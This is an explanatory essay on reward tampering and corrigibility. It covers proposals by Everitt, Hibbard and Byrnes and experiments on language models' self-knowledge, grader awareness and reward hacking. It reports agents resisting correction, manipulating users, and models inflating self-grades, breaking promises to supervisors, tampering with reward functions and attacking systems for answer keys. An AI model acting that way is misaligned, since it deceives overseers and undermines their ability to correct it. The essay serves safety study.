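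This solution needs the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that a square contains a diamond. One world model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent changes from one format to the other, a fixed reward function will treat 90% confidence as 10%. An agent that foresees this may want to preserve its current world model along with its reward function, so it could resist improvements to its own understanding. The paper shows that an agent that ignores such future changes lacks this incentive, provided the reward function is fixed and the world model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

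### An agent that wants to learn its goal

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that has a positive reason to visit the user, because it treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's instructions as evidence about it. In the grid, if the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. It comes close to endorsing correction, but it values correction only as information about the intended reward function.

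Such an agent must not be able to choose what it will learn. In their 2016 paper on wireheading, Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Someone who holds a picture of milk in front of their eyes as they open the door breaks this rule. Likewise, an agent should not expect any action to move its beliefs about its goal in a particular direction, but it can still learn from what it observes afterward.

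Designers have to specify how the user's instructions relate to the intended goal, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relation from experience. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction as uninformative. It may also value information too highly, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

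Alternatively, the agent can predict which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent then pursues that reward function, so pressuring the user gains it nothing. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the process went wrong, the user could replace it with one that uses whatever reward function is in place.

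### Hibbard's self-modeling agents

In these examples, the agent might tamper with a register or a parameter, or with people if its reward depends on what they value. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) tries to prevent this in an agent that learns a model of its own values.

An ordinary planner works out the value of an action by searching through possible futures. Hibbard points out that a planner with limited computing power can't use this method to find out how much better it would do with more, because it can't carry out the larger calculation. His agent learns from its own record instead. At time t, it looks back at each earlier step i and calculates how much utility followed:

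value(i) = (Σ γ^(j−i) u_j) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here u_j is the utility at step j, and the sum runs from step i to step t. The division corrects for a short record. With γ = 0.9 and utilities of 1, 0 and 1, the value is 1.81 / 0.271, or about 6.7, compared with 10 if the utility were 1 at every step.

Hibbard's agent adds these values to its observations, and its world model learns to predict them along with its other observations, so the agent must in effect form a concept of its own values. To choose an action, it predicts the value that would follow each option and picks the option with the highest. It can learn, for example, that chess programs play better when they search deeper, and use this to predict how well an improved version of itself would do.

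If people's judgements supply the utility, this agent might learn that it can increase its utility by changing the people. Suppose the household robot's utility comes from its owner's rating of each evening. If the robot uses the owner's current ratings, it keeps up with changes in what the owner wants, but it could also raise the ratings by putting a sedative in the owner's tea. It could instead judge everything by the owner's values on a set date, which its designers would move forward from time to time. Sedating the owner would then no longer increase its utility. But the robot would plan using the values from the date currently set, so it would have a reason to stop the designers from changing that date. Hibbard noted that an agent in this position may change its own definition, which is the same resistance to correction that realistic agents show.

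His solution is to use current ratings but give a value of 0 to any action that raises them by changing the people. For each past action, the agent compares two judgements of the same history:

δ = (value according to people after the action) − (value according to people just before it)

Suppose the owner would have rated the following week at 0.4 before drinking the tea, and rates the same week at 0.9 afterwards. Then δ = 0.5, so the robot records a value of 0 for sedating the owner. If the robot had instead earned a better rating by cleaning the kitchen, the owner would have rated the clean kitchen the same before and after the cleaning, so δ would be zero and the action would keep its value.

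Hibbard offers three versions of the test. The strictest rejects an action if δ is positive at any later time. Another rejects it only if δ is positive on average, and the third gives more weight to later judgements. All three could also penalize good influences. A robot that taught its owner to enjoy cooking might make the owner rate the same evenings more highly, and the strictest test would then reject the teaching, just as it rejects the sedative.

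The test also applies only to past actions. The agent will avoid corrupting people in the future only if its world model generalizes correctly from the actions that received a value of 0. It might learn that sedating people has a value of 0 without learning the same about flattering them. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model will generalize correctly, and suggests that safety may have to rest on statistical confidence instead. Such confidence is weak protection against a kind of manipulation that the agent has never tried.

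### Fixing the value of reward at neutral

Byrnes's proposals act on the values of particular concepts. In the earlier table, locking the value of reward at neutral would stop the second robot from building its device, because a full register would be worth nothing to it. But its scores would then be the same as the first robot's, so it would still have an incentive to protect its present goals and would disable the updating routine to keep loading racks.

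As long as the agent keeps learning, the lock requires interpretability tools, which let people read what a network has learned. For example, after designers lock "the number in my register", the robot might form a concept of the electrical charge that stores the number.

### Giving value to continued correction

Byrnes also proposes giving a very high value to the concept of "the demon continuing to edit unperturbed". A precisely designed reward function might produce this value through ordinary learning, though he suspects designers would need interpretability tools to make the rewards precise enough. With such tools, they could skip the training and set the value by hand. He considers this more promising than keeping the agent unaware of its situation or defending the demon with computer security.

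*Plan for mediocre alignment* describes how such an edit might work, using the concept of human flourishing. The agent watches videos, and designers record which parts of its network become active when a character says "human flourishing". They study when else those parts are active and what they connect to, to check that they haven't just found the concept of someone saying the words. They then edit the value function to give the concept a very high value, and perhaps set all other values to zero.

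Byrnes chose human flourishing partly because "I am being corrigible and helpful" is much harder to find. Without very good interpretability tools, designers could find that concept only by catching the agent while it was sincerely being helpful, but they couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it was sincere or pretending for some other purpose. He calls this the "first-person problem".

The concept of continued correction may be somewhat easier to find, because whether a routine is running doesn't depend on the agent's motives. Designers could pause the routine, tell the agent, and look for activity that changes. But they would still have to distinguish "my values are being updated" from "some machine's values are being updated". If they assigned high value to the second concept, the robot with the service manual might protect the updating of unit 0417 without realizing that it is unit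 0417 itself.

The exact content of the concept matters too. An agent that highly values one particular routine running undisturbed might defend it against its own designers when they want to repair or replace it. If the agent instead values being corrected by people, it might let them replace the routine, but then its concept of a legitimate correction has to be right. Researchers would have to use interpretability tools to find out what the concept covers in cases that haven't happened yet, and looking at when it has been active so far may not be enough.

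Designers also can't edit a concept until the agent has formed it, and by then the agent may understand enough to resist. Byrnes hopes for a period when the agent understands the concept but isn't yet willing and able to undermine the plan. The edited value must then stay dominant. An agent that values only one thing may neglect to charge its battery, so useful steps like charging need some value of their own. Byrnes accepts that the agent might later decide to pursue those steps at the expense of the original goal.

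It isn't clear that an agent should always endorse changes to its desires. Byrnes wants an AI with bad desires to welcome change and one with good desires to resist it. He would like an AI to be either happy about the editing process or unable to stop it, and he wants most of the editing done before the AI can do anything large and irreversible. If the process is a continuing one, he says it is "not at all clear" to him how to intervene on an AI's preferences about its own preferences.

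The plan based on human flourishing mostly avoids that problem by making one edit and then stopping, which leaves no continuing routine for the agent to sabotage, but also none to correct mistakes. As the agent learns more, its concept of human flourishing may split into several concepts that used to go together, and the agent alone decides which to keep valuing.

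## What experiments on language models show

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, such as a program that tests the model's code, scores each answer and so acts as the reward function. Experimenters can question such a model, retrain copies of it and read its internal activity, so they can test claims about endogenous concepts that are hard to test in people or animals.

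Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the model represents facts about itself, whether it represents what scores it, and whether it acts for the sake of the score. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. A model might describe its grader accurately without valuing the grade, just as the household robot could predict its register without valuing it.

### Whether a model represents facts about itself

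Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were given the words "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the words in a separate conversation and checked its prediction against its reply.

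They also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. If a model's knowledge of itself came only from such records, the second model should predict the first as well as the first predicts itself. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

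In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from a different model. They gave it no new training in self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves: the network computes that it would reply "Fuji", then reads off the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review. It would also mean that a model can predict itself by running its ordinary computation, with no concept of that computation, much as the robot uses its planner without thinking about it. The self-prediction advantage also disappeared for a more general trait. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a challenge such as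 "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out another weakness of comparing two models: the second may do worse simply because it learned from different data or generalizes differently. In that paper's experiments, a model's answers to questions about grammar and word prediction tracked its own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

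Studies of learned tendencies come closer to testing whether a model has a concept of its own values. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites several in which models could sometimes describe rules they had learned only from examples. In one, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. A model might learn to count a flat's size twice as heavily as its rent. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that the models stated their weights accurately and that strong controls ruled out guessing from the input. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their own processing. That distinction matters for introspection, but an accurate stored belief about one's own weights is still an endogenous concept.

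Such beliefs may form late in training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* finds that models learn to make good decisions long before they can report on themselves accurately, and that this second ability then emerges suddenly. This fits Byrnes's view that an agent can act on its values before it has a concept of them.

In late 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect changes to their own activity. He added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activations, then asked whether the model noticed anything (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). Claude models sometimes detected these injections. Lindsey treats Binder's results as evidence of self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for explicit awareness of one's own processing.

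Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass the injection test by noticing only that something is unusual. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's own model because outsiders have no access to it. They also cite Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept.

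Other apparent successes turned out to depend on the input. In one experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, and these matched or beat the models. When the team scrambled the data so that the labels were no longer related to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

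*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the same standard to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The paper compares a model's judgement of its own temperature with another model's judgement from the same prompt and sentence. A model with access to its own state should judge the temperature more accurately than the other model.

In a larger test, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared the self-descriptions of twelve models from six laboratories with a baseline built from the behaviour of other models. The paper's subtitle calls these self-descriptions "generic", and they did not improve as the models became more capable. A model can therefore have a fairly good concept of language models in general and apply it to itself without representing what is particular to its own values.

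### Whether a model represents what scores it

A model may represent how well it is doing without representing a grader. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's hidden activity, to estimate the probability that the model's answer to a maths problem would be correct. The probe worked about as well when it read fewer than 1% of the neurons, which Xu and colleagues call "value neurons", as when it read all of them. They also found neurons whose activity tracks temporal-difference errors, rising after an unexpectedly good step and falling after a mistake.

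Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Doing the same to random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. In a test on one of the layers, the model's recall of facts barely changed. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with neurons with unusually large activations.

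The reward in this study is the correctness of the answer. A model doesn't need a concept of value to estimate that "this will probably come out right", just as MuZero doesn't need one to output "value 8". The study shows that a language model may contain something like part of a value function, but leaves open whether the model represents its grader.

Better evidence comes from what models write while they reason. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 and newer models. During some reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, the models wrote more about how their tasks were scored or overseen. The increase appeared in games and in tests of ability and alignment. The researchers call this reasoning "metagaming". On OpenAI's research blog, they apply the term to models in training, under evaluation or in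 use.

The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions the published examples. One comes from o3's answer to a question in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Such a question can itself prompt thoughts about testing, so this example is weak evidence of a general habit. The increase over training is harder to explain this way, because it also appeared in other settings.

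Thinking about a grader also doesn't imply cheating. *SCARCE* (2026) describes agents that bid for time in a shared coding project. One model, GLM-5.3, sometimes had exactly zero seconds left, so it couldn't make a valid bid. It reasoned that the graders were probably checking whether it would notice, and decided to report the zero honestly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise say that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

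Written reasoning can also leave things out. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts experiments in which models used hints planted in their prompts but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Probes can reveal some of what is left out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes such results from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore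 affected what the model did, but a belief about how to do the task could have the same effect.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models direct control over their reward. They first prove that an agent which maximizes reward should use such control. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, working on the task earns at most r_task on average, which is less than 1, and the agent can always manipulate the measurement to get 1. Then:

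Q(manipulate) − Q(task) ≥ 1 − r_task

Q is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking that action. An agent that always manipulates gets 1 / (1 − γ). An agent that works once and manipulates from then on gets at most r_task + γ / (1 − γ), which is 1 − r_task less. If honest work gives a reward of 0.2, the agent gets 0.8 less for each step of honest work than it would by manipulating. The proof shows which policy gets the most reward, but a particular learner may never find it.

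Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- In *Control*, an external score determined the reward.
- In *Honest*, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external score still determined the reward.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model's own grade was the reward.

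Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward. Training used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, for 500 rounds over 100 examples. Each update compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards and adjusted how likely the model was to produce both the answer and the grade.

When Llama wrote summaries in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Under Selfgrade, grade inflation (the average self-grade minus the average accuracy) reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

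In the Honest condition, inflation was about 0.55 for summaries and near zero or negative for the other two tasks. So control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation for summaries. Some of the rest may come from the external measure, ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can get a low score, so even a fair self-grade may look inflated.

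These models didn't need a concept of reward to inflate their grades. A habit of writing high grades is enough to explain the result, as Turner's argument about policy-gradient methods would suggest. Suppose the running average is 0.6. If the model happens to write 0.9, the update makes that grade more likely, while a grade of 0.4 would become less likely. The answer that came with the high grade also becomes more likely, whether it is good or bad.

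Experimenters could test whether the trained model wants reward by telling it that low grades now earn the reward, and seeing what it writes before any further training. A model that wanted reward and believed the announcement would start writing low grades, while a model with only a habit would keep writing high ones.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that aims to please users acts the same as one that aims to please the grader when the same behaviour pleases both, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs to make pleasing users conflict with pleasing the grader.

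They did this by training models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that presented a claim as true. In one set, the grader prefers one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another, and a matching set reverses the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how often the copies wrote code in the first style:

Δ = logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

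R is the fraction of programs in that style, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means the model agrees with the grader. The logit scale keeps the measure useful when a style is already very common or very rare.

The test depends on a conflict between grader and users, because in early trials with only one authority, models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared that authority's preferences. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

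To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which authority a copy had been trained to please. When users conflicted with the grader, it failed in three of four evaluations for the copy trained to please users, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

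They then tested four snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

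| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the rounded percentages. The late snapshot already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so it didn't learn to do so from them. But believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. The gap was also much larger in the late snapshot on a second test, about falsifying records.

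The models in these tests also applied the concept of a grader to themselves, unlike the robot that read the manual for unit 0417. One late snapshot wrote that "as ChatGPT, we must produce code that would score well in RLVR code graders", where RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Højmark and colleagues chose their transcripts by hand, so this example shows only that such reasoning occurs. In the same transcript, the model recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, so it may not have been knowingly choosing between them. The researchers concluded that better recall of the documents could not adequately explain the rise during training.

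The evidence comes mostly from short coding tasks and a single training run. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. The released version of o3 may behave differently, since it scored lower than the late snapshot in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. A commenter there suggested that later safety training had undone or masked the drive.

### Models trained on exploitable tasks

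*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that allowed this. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models had learned more than a few specific hacks.

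Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training tasks that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model attacked other computer systems without authorization to get an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Before this training, the model never made such attacks.

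However, the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misaligned action would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or to obtain reward beyond the current episode. In Byrnes's terms, this looks more like a weak wireheading drive than a strong one, since the model seems to have other aims when no grader is present. So far, the model also lacks the motive to resist shutdown that Byrnes expects in an agent planning to wirehead.

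Similar concerns have come up outside controlled studies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the behaviour of agents in an incident that July seemed aimed mainly at understanding how their scorer worked.

Other experiments produced milder results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, and reports no case of a model taking on a malicious persona in its evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used open-weight models to repeat a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack became misaligned in unrelated settings. Their models hacked consistently, but the wider misalignment was less consistent.

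EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning didn't produce high rates of hacking in any run within the researchers' budget. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task that contained errors but passed weak tests. A high score on a flawed test therefore isn't enough to show that a model is exploiting the test, let alone that it values the score.

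### Three ways to read reward-directed behaviour

A model that raises its score in an unintended way might value a concept of reward or of its grader. It might instead have a habit that training happened to strengthen, or it might be imitating what people have written about AI systems that cheat. These explanations predict different results in some experiments:

| Experiment | Valued concept | Habit | Imitation |
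|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model's belief about what the grader rewards | Behaviour follows the belief | No change | Behaviour may follow the belief |
| Give the same model more reinforcement learning | Sensitivity to such beliefs may grow | The habit grows, but not the sensitivity | Little change, unless training prompts more imitation |
| Remove text about reward-seeking AI before training | The behaviour can still appear | The behaviour can still appear | The behaviour becomes rarer |
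| Suppress the internal representation of the grader | The behaviour weakens | Little change | The behaviour may weaken |

Africa and Ting's results fit the habit explanation well. The o3 results don't, because the model's tendency to finish tasks nearly vanished when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, and a fixed habit would not change that much. Redwood's models might still have habits, since a model can edit tests out of habit in familiar tasks and think about the grader in new ones.

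Imitation is harder to rule out. Højmark and colleagues wrote documents that describe what each authority rewards but don't show any AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour in them to copy. All the o3 snapshots began with the same training on text, yet the late one was much more sensitive to the grader. But reinforcement learning might have made the model more likely to act like the test-gaming AIs it had read about. The experiment in the table's third row would test this by removing discussions of reward hacking from the training text, repeating the reinforcement learning, and measuring Δ again.

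Imitation and valuing a concept may also be hard to separate in practice. Anthropic has described a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, which are learned graders that score a model's answers. Højmark and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind used invented documents to teach models which answers reward models score highly, and that the models then behaved accordingly. Anthropic's researchers conclude from tests in new situations that their model has internalized the objective. If a model learns about a grader from text and then works out how to score well in unfamiliar cases, it is doing more than imitating the text.

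Even a model that wants to please its grader might not value its own reward signal. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for both the program that computes reward in training, which is an endogenous concept, and evaluators and monitors that have no part in the model's learning, which are exogenous concepts. To test which kind a model cares about, experimenters could tell it that a grader will score its answer but that nobody will use the score in training. A model that cared about passing tests would still try to score well, unlike one that cared only about reward.

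Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to such neighbouring motives, which are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A model might also want a high score only as a means, for example to prevent its developers from changing its goals. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly try to please the grader without an ulterior motive. Qi and colleagues looked for self-preservation and did not find it, which fits this view. A more demanding test would convince a model that a grader's score can no longer affect its future, then check whether it still tries to score well.

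### Differences from an agent with a separate value function

Byrnes's agent has a value function and a planner that an engineer can find in memory. The language models in these experiments are single networks that produce text, including their written reasoning. Africa and Ting's training method used an average of past rewards instead of a value function. Xu and colleagues had to train a probe to find anything like a value function inside a model, and nobody has shown that their value neurons score plans the way Byrnes's value function does. A language model may compare plans as it reasons, but showing that it has a planner would require the kind of evidence that Bush and colleagues collected for DRC.

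It is therefore harder to say what "valuing a concept" means in these models. In Byrnes's agent, it means the concept adds to the value function's score. In a language model, the closest measure so far is how much behaviour changes when experimenters change a belief about the grader or suppress its representation. Designers also can't just lock the value of reward at neutral, because no separate table or function stores that value.

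A language model learns about rewards, graders and cheating from text before its first round of reinforcement learning, so blocking doesn't protect it the way it can protect an agent that forms its concept of reward late.
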